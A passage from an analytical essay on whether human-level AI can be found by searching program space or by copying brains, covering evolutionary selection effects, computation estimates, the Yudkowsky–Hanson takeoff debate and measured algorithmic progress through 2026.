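Without the self-indication assumption, you need evidence that not every observer would see. Echolocation is an example, because humans could have evolved without bats. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth then makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

Clever animals outside our own ancestry provide the same kind of evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl and, after repeatedly probing the bowl and returning to its den, pulls out the cork. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook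 without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

Memory, learning and tool use evolved several times from very simple beginnings. This is good evidence that evolving these abilities did not require extraordinary luck.

The evolution of intelligence in separate lineages isn't evidence about how likely evolution was to produce the traits they inherited from a common ancestor. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so their evolution may have been arbitrarily unlikely. The ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

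It is also uncertain how hard the last step is, from crow or elephant to human, because only humans have taken it. Their being the only ones isn't strong evidence that the step is hard. The first species to take it tends to take over the niche and drive its rivals to extinction, as humans did, so observers would usually find themselves alone whether the step was hard or easy. Clever behaviour can also come from an algorithm that can't easily be developed into general intelligence. A chess program beats every human at chess but is hard to adapt to other tasks, and the same might be true of an octopus's brain.

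### Five locks and one hour

The dates of evolutionary events provide further evidence. Robin Hanson imagines people who each have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear only about the people who open all five. Those people typically spend about the same time on each of the three hardest locks, 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because anyone who spent much longer on one ran out of time. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take them about that long. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the time spent on one hard lock.

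A hard step in evolution is one that would take longer, on average, than the Earth's whole habitable period. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. The Earth probably has about a fifth of that period left, so among planets that produce intelligence, the share that do so at least this early is about 0.8^n. That is 21% for seven hard steps, 1% for twenty, and two in ten billion for a hundred. So human evolution probably didn't depend on hundreds of hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

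But the dates don't limit how hard any one step was. A hard step is like a wide coupling in Silva's model, where many choices have to change together before the score changes. The record is consistent with a few very wide couplings, but not with such couplings throughout the path.

Brandon Carter, the physicist who devised the model, concluded from it that intelligence probably takes much longer to evolve, typically, than the lifetime of a planet, so most planets like ours never produce intelligent life. He reasoned that nothing in biology suggests the two times should be close, and that if intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would probably have appeared earlier.

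The evidence for step 2 is strongest for the period between the first nervous systems and brains like a crow's. If most of what an AI designer needs to understand evolved after the first neurons, this period covers much of the relevant evolution.

### How much computation evolution used

The second version of the argument requires an estimate of the computation in evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom based theirs on the number of neurons in all animals. They assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 10^24 neurons, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. To repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate all these neurons a billion times faster than real time. They estimated that this would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons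 are. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10^16 operations a second.

The lower figure looks like a mistake. Their least computationally demanding models need about one operation per neuron per second, which gives 10^34. At the pace of hardware progress they assumed, that much computation was about 120 years away.

In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave Bostrom's range as 10^30 to 10^40 operations a second for a year. He estimated that $500 billion would buy about 10^20, which is ten to twenty orders of magnitude less.

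Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used evolution as one of six ways to estimate the computation needed to train a "transformative" AI, one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists her assumptions. Neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. On average, about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and each brain performed about 10^4 operations a second, roughly as many as a roundworm's. Multiplying these gives 10^41 operations. Cotra treated this as a soft upper limit and gave it a weight of 10%.

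Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes another of the six, which counts only the computation one human brain performs as it matures. Cotra's central estimate for a brain was about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over 30 years.

Critics objected that evolution also needed a world for the animals to live in, and that Cotra hadn't counted the computation needed to simulate one. Estimates of this extra computation range from negligible to 10^60 operations, the figure for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. A commenter under *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* replied that the world might not have to be complicated, since an AI could play fairly simple games for a very long time.

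Ege Erdil based his estimate on energy instead of counting animals. He calculated how much computation all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun could power if the computation were as efficient as physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated the calculation with the efficiency of a human body.

All these numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have trained very capable models with far less computation. A widely cited outside estimate is that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

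| What the figure covers | Total operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain over 30 years | 10^24 |
| Training GPT-4 (outside estimate) | 2 × 10^25 |
| Sunlight, at a human body's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^40 |
| All nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| All nervous systems (Shulman and Bostrom, as published) | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Sunlight, at the physical limit (Erdil) | 10^45 |
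| Every molecule on Earth | 10^60 |

By that estimate, GPT-4 took about 5 × 10^15 times less computation than Cotra estimated for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom had expected large savings, because natural selection wastes computation on lethal mutations and contests with parasites, and mostly doesn't select for intelligence. They couldn't say whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

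But these savings didn't come from running evolution more efficiently. Gradient descent uses slope information that mutation doesn't use, and the models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolved. Nobody yet knows how much computation a search would need without either advantage.

### When copying works

An engineer who learns from brains instead of repeating evolution is building by analogy. This approach is sound if the copied feature helps make the original work and does the same job in the new system.

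Flying machines illustrate both conditions. Readers of Yudkowsky's *Failure by Analogy* (2008) discussed why an inventor would put a beak on one. A beak fails the first condition because it isn't what keeps a bird in the air. Flapping meets the first condition but fails the second in a machine too heavy for its engine. A wing that pushes air downwards as it moves forward meets both.

Yudkowsky thought that people who built neural networks because brains are made of neurons had not checked either condition. He called this "science by voodoo doll" in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008). He pointed out that earthworms have neurons too, and that the "neurons" in a program resemble real ones about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot.

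He contrasted this with a computer chip that adds. The designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would perform it, and the proof doesn't mention abacuses. The chip's beads of solder look a little like the beads of an abacus, but that isn't why it works. Similarly, the Wright brothers looked at birds, but they could explain to someone who had never seen a bird how a wing produces lift. Yudkowsky challenged AI designers to explain, without mentioning brains, how their networks would produce intelligence, and thought that those who couldn't would not succeed.

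He also suggested that neurons might be an accident of history. Evolution can get stuck with a poor building material because replacing it would take many simultaneous changes. John McCarthy had made a related point in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which responded to a draft of Moravec's. McCarthy argued that if Moravec meant that AI should use neural networks because animals do, the argument was fallacious, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".

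Hanson's *Abstraction, Not Analogy* rejects the division of features into deep and surface ones, and argues that shared features matter when they are relevant to your purpose. A hammer's colour, for example, is irrelevant to how hard it is to carry, but matters a lot if you want to hang it on a wall as art. This view seems right, and it is close to the first condition above. It didn't help a designer much in 2008, though, because nobody knew which features of the brain were relevant to thinking.

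Several readers defended analogy as a source of guesses. Yudkowsky accepts this for mathematics, where you can prove the guess afterwards. The same defence works wherever guesses are easy to test. If analogies are right one time in a hundred, they are poor evidence that a given design will work, but an excellent guide for someone who can test a hundred designs and would otherwise be choosing programs at random.

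### Neural networks

Language models have refuted Yudkowsky's claim that building a neural network and expecting it to think is like building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it will walk. He made an exception only for a network as similar to human brains as they are to one another. Language models are far less similar to brains than that, yet they write essays and prove theorems.

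His argument holds up better than his prediction. Resembling the brain didn't guarantee that a network would be capable, since many earlier networks resembled it just as much and could do very little. He also said he respected people who used gradient descent and understood its limits. His example of the mistake was the company Artificial Development, which had raised millions of dollars.

Yudkowsky overestimated how much a designer has to understand. He argued that if an adding circuit gives the wrong answer, you can find the fault, but if a network fails to be intelligent, you have no identifiable mistake to correct. Training avoids this problem by measuring the error and adjusting every weight a little, without anyone knowing what was wrong. The analogy with the brain only had to suggest a kind of system, many simple units with adjustable connections, in which such small adjustments add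 up to good performance. Search could then find the rest of the design. Developers built today's models even though they still can't meet Yudkowsky's challenge in any detail.

Some of the resemblance between networks and brains also appeared without anyone copying it. Moravec noted in 1976 that neurons near the retina detect edges and curvature. The early units that Olah and his colleagues found in InceptionV1 learned to detect them too. As with the octopus, two different searches produced similar solutions. This is evidence of a regularity that comes from the task of seeing, and it gives designers some reason to expect other parts of the brain to be worth copying.

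### Copying a whole brain

Whole-brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain, avoids the first condition because it copies every feature of the brain, so you don't need to know which ones make it intelligent. Grace compares this to stealing a technology rather than designing it. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked box nearby, getting better at picking locks would bring you nothing for years and then a huge leap.

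In practice, even an emulation has to leave out some details of the brain, and nobody knows which ones matter. The computing power it needs depends heavily on which are included. Shulman and Bostrom cite simple models of a neuron that take about 1,000 operations a second, a realistic electrical model that takes 1.2 million, and more detailed ones that take up to about 10 billion. For the 10^11 neurons of a human brain, that means 10^14 to 10^21 operations a second, a ten-million-fold range.

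A reader of Yudkowsky's argued that accurate simulations of the retina and the auditory cortex already behaved as expected. Yudkowsky agreed that emulation would eventually succeed if you were willing to ignore ethics and debug faulty copies of people. But he doubted that anyone had yet reproduced a useful function of a neural circuit by accurately copying its neurons without understanding what the circuit did.

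Christiano expected that understanding the brain and copying it would advance together. He thought researchers would learn principles from the brain that they could use in other AI systems long before a complete emulation was affordable, so emulation might never arrive first. Ordinary machine learning has since advanced without depending on progress in either understanding or copying the brain.

### Designs from other software

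Analogies between programs are easier to check, because you can read both programs and test the new one immediately. Cotra describes Deep TabNine, a code-completion service. In 2019 its makers took GPT-2, a network trained to predict ordinary text, and trained it further on about two million files of code. GPT-2 is a transformer, a design that researchers first developed for natural language. The design also worked for code, probably because code, like natural language, is a sequence of symbols in which the earlier ones help to predict the next.

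Transfer fails when a part depends on its old surroundings, as the learning rates in some AutoML-Zero programs did. Such dependencies are much easier to find in software than in a brain.

### Where search and analogy come apart

Search and analogy both benefit if programs consist of parts that work independently, but only analogy requires this, because you have to separate a principle from one system to use it in another. Search can work if small changes to a good program have a fair chance of leading to a better one, as it did with Wolfram's rule arrays.

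Copying a whole system doesn't need either regularity. Suppose Shulman and Bostrom's hard world is the real one, and the human brain is the result of luck that occurs on only one planet in 10^1000. Step 2 would then be false, and an evolutionary search on the scale of the Earth's would almost certainly fail. But the brain would still exist, and an engineer who copied it accurately wouldn't need the same luck. The selection effect therefore weakens the case for search but doesn't affect the case for emulation.

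Improving on the copy would still take understanding or further search. In the hard world, no smooth path led to the human brain, but there might still be one from the brain to better minds.

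## What the views imply for forecasts of AI progress

Husfeldt and Häggström made opposite forecasts in 2015. Husfeldt wrote that no technique of the time came close to even a fool's intelligence, though he added that they were all very new on a historical scale. He thought that if his argument was right, people might as well worry about overpopulation on Venus as about superintelligence. Häggström thought there was a good chance of superintelligence by 2100, perhaps much sooner. He couldn't tell whether symbolic reasoning or machine learning was more promising, but he saw many possible ways forward.

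To illustrate what a program of Einstein's brain would do, Husfeldt's essay lists three things you might ask of it: add 5 and 5, say whether it likes Brahms, and prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November that he had found using Claude, the company's language model. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Husfeldt's imaginary program would have given the same answer as Einstein, so it presumably couldn't have proved the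 hypothesis.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. The length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

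Current models aren't superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, since none is much smarter than people at everything. So Husfeldt's forecast hasn't failed yet, and Häggström's, which has 74 years left, hasn't come true. But people have clearly found very capable programs, using the statistical methods that Husfeldt doubted. It remains open whether still better programs get harder to find, and how quickly.

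Wolfram published his view in 2024, after GPT-4, so he was explaining a success rather than predicting one. His view still matters for forecasts, because if trained networks have few parts that a designer can understand and improve, progress has to come mostly from more searching, and therefore from more computing power.

Häggström now thinks superintelligence may be close. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), he cites two former OpenAI employees, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who think AI systems may replace people as the leading developers of AI within a few years. Companies could then run hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers, and superintelligence might follow within months. That would depend on how much each discovery helps with the next one.

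### Many small insights or a few large ones

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in 2008, in a blog debate later published as a book. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, each of which opens up a large region of the search space at once. Hanson agreed that insights differ enormously in how many problems they help with, and guessed that their breadth roughly follows a power law, with many narrow insights and a few broad ones.

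Hanson thinks minds are like cities, which work because people have got a great many details right. In 2006 the land in and around New York was worth about $28 trillion, mainly because people wanted to be near other people there. Yet nobody expects a genius to discover a mathematical theory of cities, use it to build a vastly better city and take over the world.

Hanson's historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. He had many of the main ideas long before anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that travelling through time to see modern tools would have helped Engelbart much, because those tools also needed countless small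 improvements from a large community of builders and users.

If Yudkowsky is right, progress should come in jumps, and a team with one big insight could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson's view implies that AI should instead improve gradually in many places at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the process Hanson expected to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways.

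The two also disagreed about Cyc, the store of everyday knowledge that Lenat's team was entering by hand. Hanson found it plausible that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky called the project hopeless, arguing that storing the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" doesn't give a computer any knowledge of Paris. Each turned out to be partly right. Language models did need an enormous amount of knowledge, but they acquired it from ordinary text through a general learning method, without anyone entering it by hand.

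### Self-improvement

Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden jump also relies on feedback. If you spend the interest from a bond, your total earnings grow by the same amount each year, but if you use it to buy more bonds, your money grows exponentially. He expected a similar change once AI systems could redesign themselves, and thought self-improvement would either stall, as EURISKO's did, or accelerate dramatically. He considered steady growth very unlikely because it would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

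A toy calculation shows what that rate is. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI, and doubling their efficiency doubles the amount of research they do each month. Suppose also that each doubling takes r times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, later ones take this many months:

| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
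| 1.9 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 18 | 61 | 461 |

In this model, any value of r other than 2 eventually leads to an explosion or a near standstill, depending on which side of 2 it falls. But this takes a long time when r is close to 2. For any r between 1.9 and 2.1, ten doublings take between 8 and 13 years, and it would be hard to tell these cases apart in the first few years. Steady growth for a decade is therefore less of a coincidence than Yudkowsky suggests.

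Hanson objected that such calculations leave too much out. Usually dozens of factors grow together, producing ordinary exponential growth whose rate rarely increases. In the toy model, for instance, doubling efficiency wouldn't double the rate of research if research also required experiments on a fixed number of computers.

Yudkowsky's evidence that returns fall slowly came from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the last steps towards it took no longer than the earlier ones. So better brains apparently didn't become much harder to find on the way to ours. Shulman and Bostrom's selection effect weakens this argument, because only a species whose evolution didn't stall partway could consider the question.

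He also pointed out that human thinking has many obvious flaws, so there should be plenty left to improve. Hanson replied that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't teach you how to make a car.

### How fast methods have improved

One way to measure progress in AI methods is to ask how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 standard tests. They then assumed that

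C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's ability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods. In three families of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from computation alone, you would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Their central estimate is therefore that the computation required for a given ability falls sixfold every year.

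The estimate is very uncertain because k differs so much between the three families. The full range is from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year.

Internal figures from Anthropic make the bottom of that range look unlikely. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated the number. Kaplan also published a graph of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. The loss has fallen over time, as it has at OpenAI, but it doesn't include the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific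 problems and write code.

In their 2020 paper *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown suggested that if efficiency only doubled every five years, people should conclude that algorithmic progress had slowed down. With a sixfold gain each year, efficiency doubles about 13 times as often.

Progress also seems to have sped up. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. This is weak evidence on its own, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that didn't contain one. But they point out that METR's task lengths also began growing faster in 2024, doubling every four months instead of every seven. The change came several months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so those models probably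 didn't start it. Ho and colleagues do think these models explain why a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low.

### Which changes mattered

An earlier study had estimated that language models' methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which changes were responsible. They altered one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes altered that amount by less than a factor of two. With all the improvements together, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older kind of network. Multiplying the improvements' separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

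The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to the amounts developers used in 2023, that this advantage reached a factor of 352. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by learning how to divide computation between larger networks and more training text. Everything else the study counted added a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

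These figures depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights. They also leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from many small improvements.

The result supports Yudkowsky's view of the size of insights, at least for that period. Hanson's power law allows for a few very large insights, but he expected details to matter more than they seem to have. However, the transformer fits Yudkowsky's idea of an insight badly, because he includes in it an understanding of what makes an idea good. Much of the transformer's advantage shows up only in networks far larger than the ones people first tried.

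Hanson better predicted whether one team would pull far ahead. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and other companies adopted it. In late 2025 the ten best models on the Rosetta Stone scale, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress.

### Whether better programs are getting harder to find

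The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. The formula that Ho and colleagues use implies that, with unchanged methods, each gain of this size would take about 26 times as much computation as the one before. Developers have needed a much smaller increase because better methods supplied a little over half of each year's gain.

Whether this counts as falling returns depends on the scale. A gain of 0.55 units corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long, so the same progress looks like a straight line on one scale and exponential growth on the other. Estimating r requires knowing how much research each improvement took, which neither scale measures.

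It's also hard to separate better methods from more computation. If an improvement helps much more in large networks, its measured value rises whenever developers build larger ones, even if nobody discovers anything new. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods. The series appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with a slightly simpler kind of transformer.

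The computation used to train notable models has been growing about fourfold a year. If that growth stopped, progress in methods might slow too. Researchers might also overlook good ideas because they couldn't test them in networks large enough to show their value.

Algorithms' dependence on scale matters for self-improvement because companies may be able to add artificial researchers much faster than they can add computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this dependence makes an explosion driven by software alone less likely. He thinks the effect is small because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress in methods every few months. At fourfold growth a year, computation increases by only about 40% in three months. He wants the companies to publish their data so that others can check his guess.

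AI systems already do some AI research. AlphaEvolve and similar systems improve code, and on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks. It is unclear how much this speeds up AI research as a whole. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report Anthropic published in February and found that the report's survey on the use of AI models provided little evidence about the overall risk. The problems included the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers.

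Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that doubling the number of artificial researchers wouldn't double the amount of research. The known attempts at self-improvement don't settle the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky either. EURISKO ran out of improvements, and the Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the code around its language model. Hanson would expect such results, but so would Yudkowsky, who thought a system had to reach a certain level before it could improve itself substantially.

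### What would count against each view

One of Häggström's readers asked in 2015 how anyone could set up a good test of whether AI would arrive this century. The views have some consequences that people could observe before 2100.

A machine much better than people at everything would refute Husfeldt's forecast. Earlier evidence against it would be models continuing to improve quickly at tasks where they have no human examples to learn from and nobody can easily check the answers. His best remaining argument is that nobody has a good test for superintelligence, so we couldn't tell whether a search had found one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't rebut this argument, because a computer could check every line of the proof.

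A long stagnation would be evidence against Häggström's view, especially if companies kept spending more. Hernandez and Brown's threshold, a doubling of efficiency every five years, is a reasonable definition of stagnation. A slowdown caused by a shortage of chips or electricity would be weaker evidence, since it could happen however much structure program space has. Ho and colleagues offer an earlier test. Extrapolating their trend, they forecast that models will complete tasks of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. If models fall well short of that without any shortage of computing power, better programs have probably become harder to find.

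If engineers took a large language model apart and rebuilt most of its abilities from pieces they understood, without training a new network, that would count against Wolfram's view. Finding a few understandable mechanisms wouldn't be enough, because he already expects programs to contain some.

Yudkowsky wrote that even an intelligence explosion lasting two years would fit his argument. If AI systems took over nearly all AI research and progress then stayed steadily exponential for a decade, he would have been wrong to consider that outcome so unlikely. It would be strong evidence against Hanson's view if one company made a discovery that put it years ahead of all the others and they couldn't copy it.
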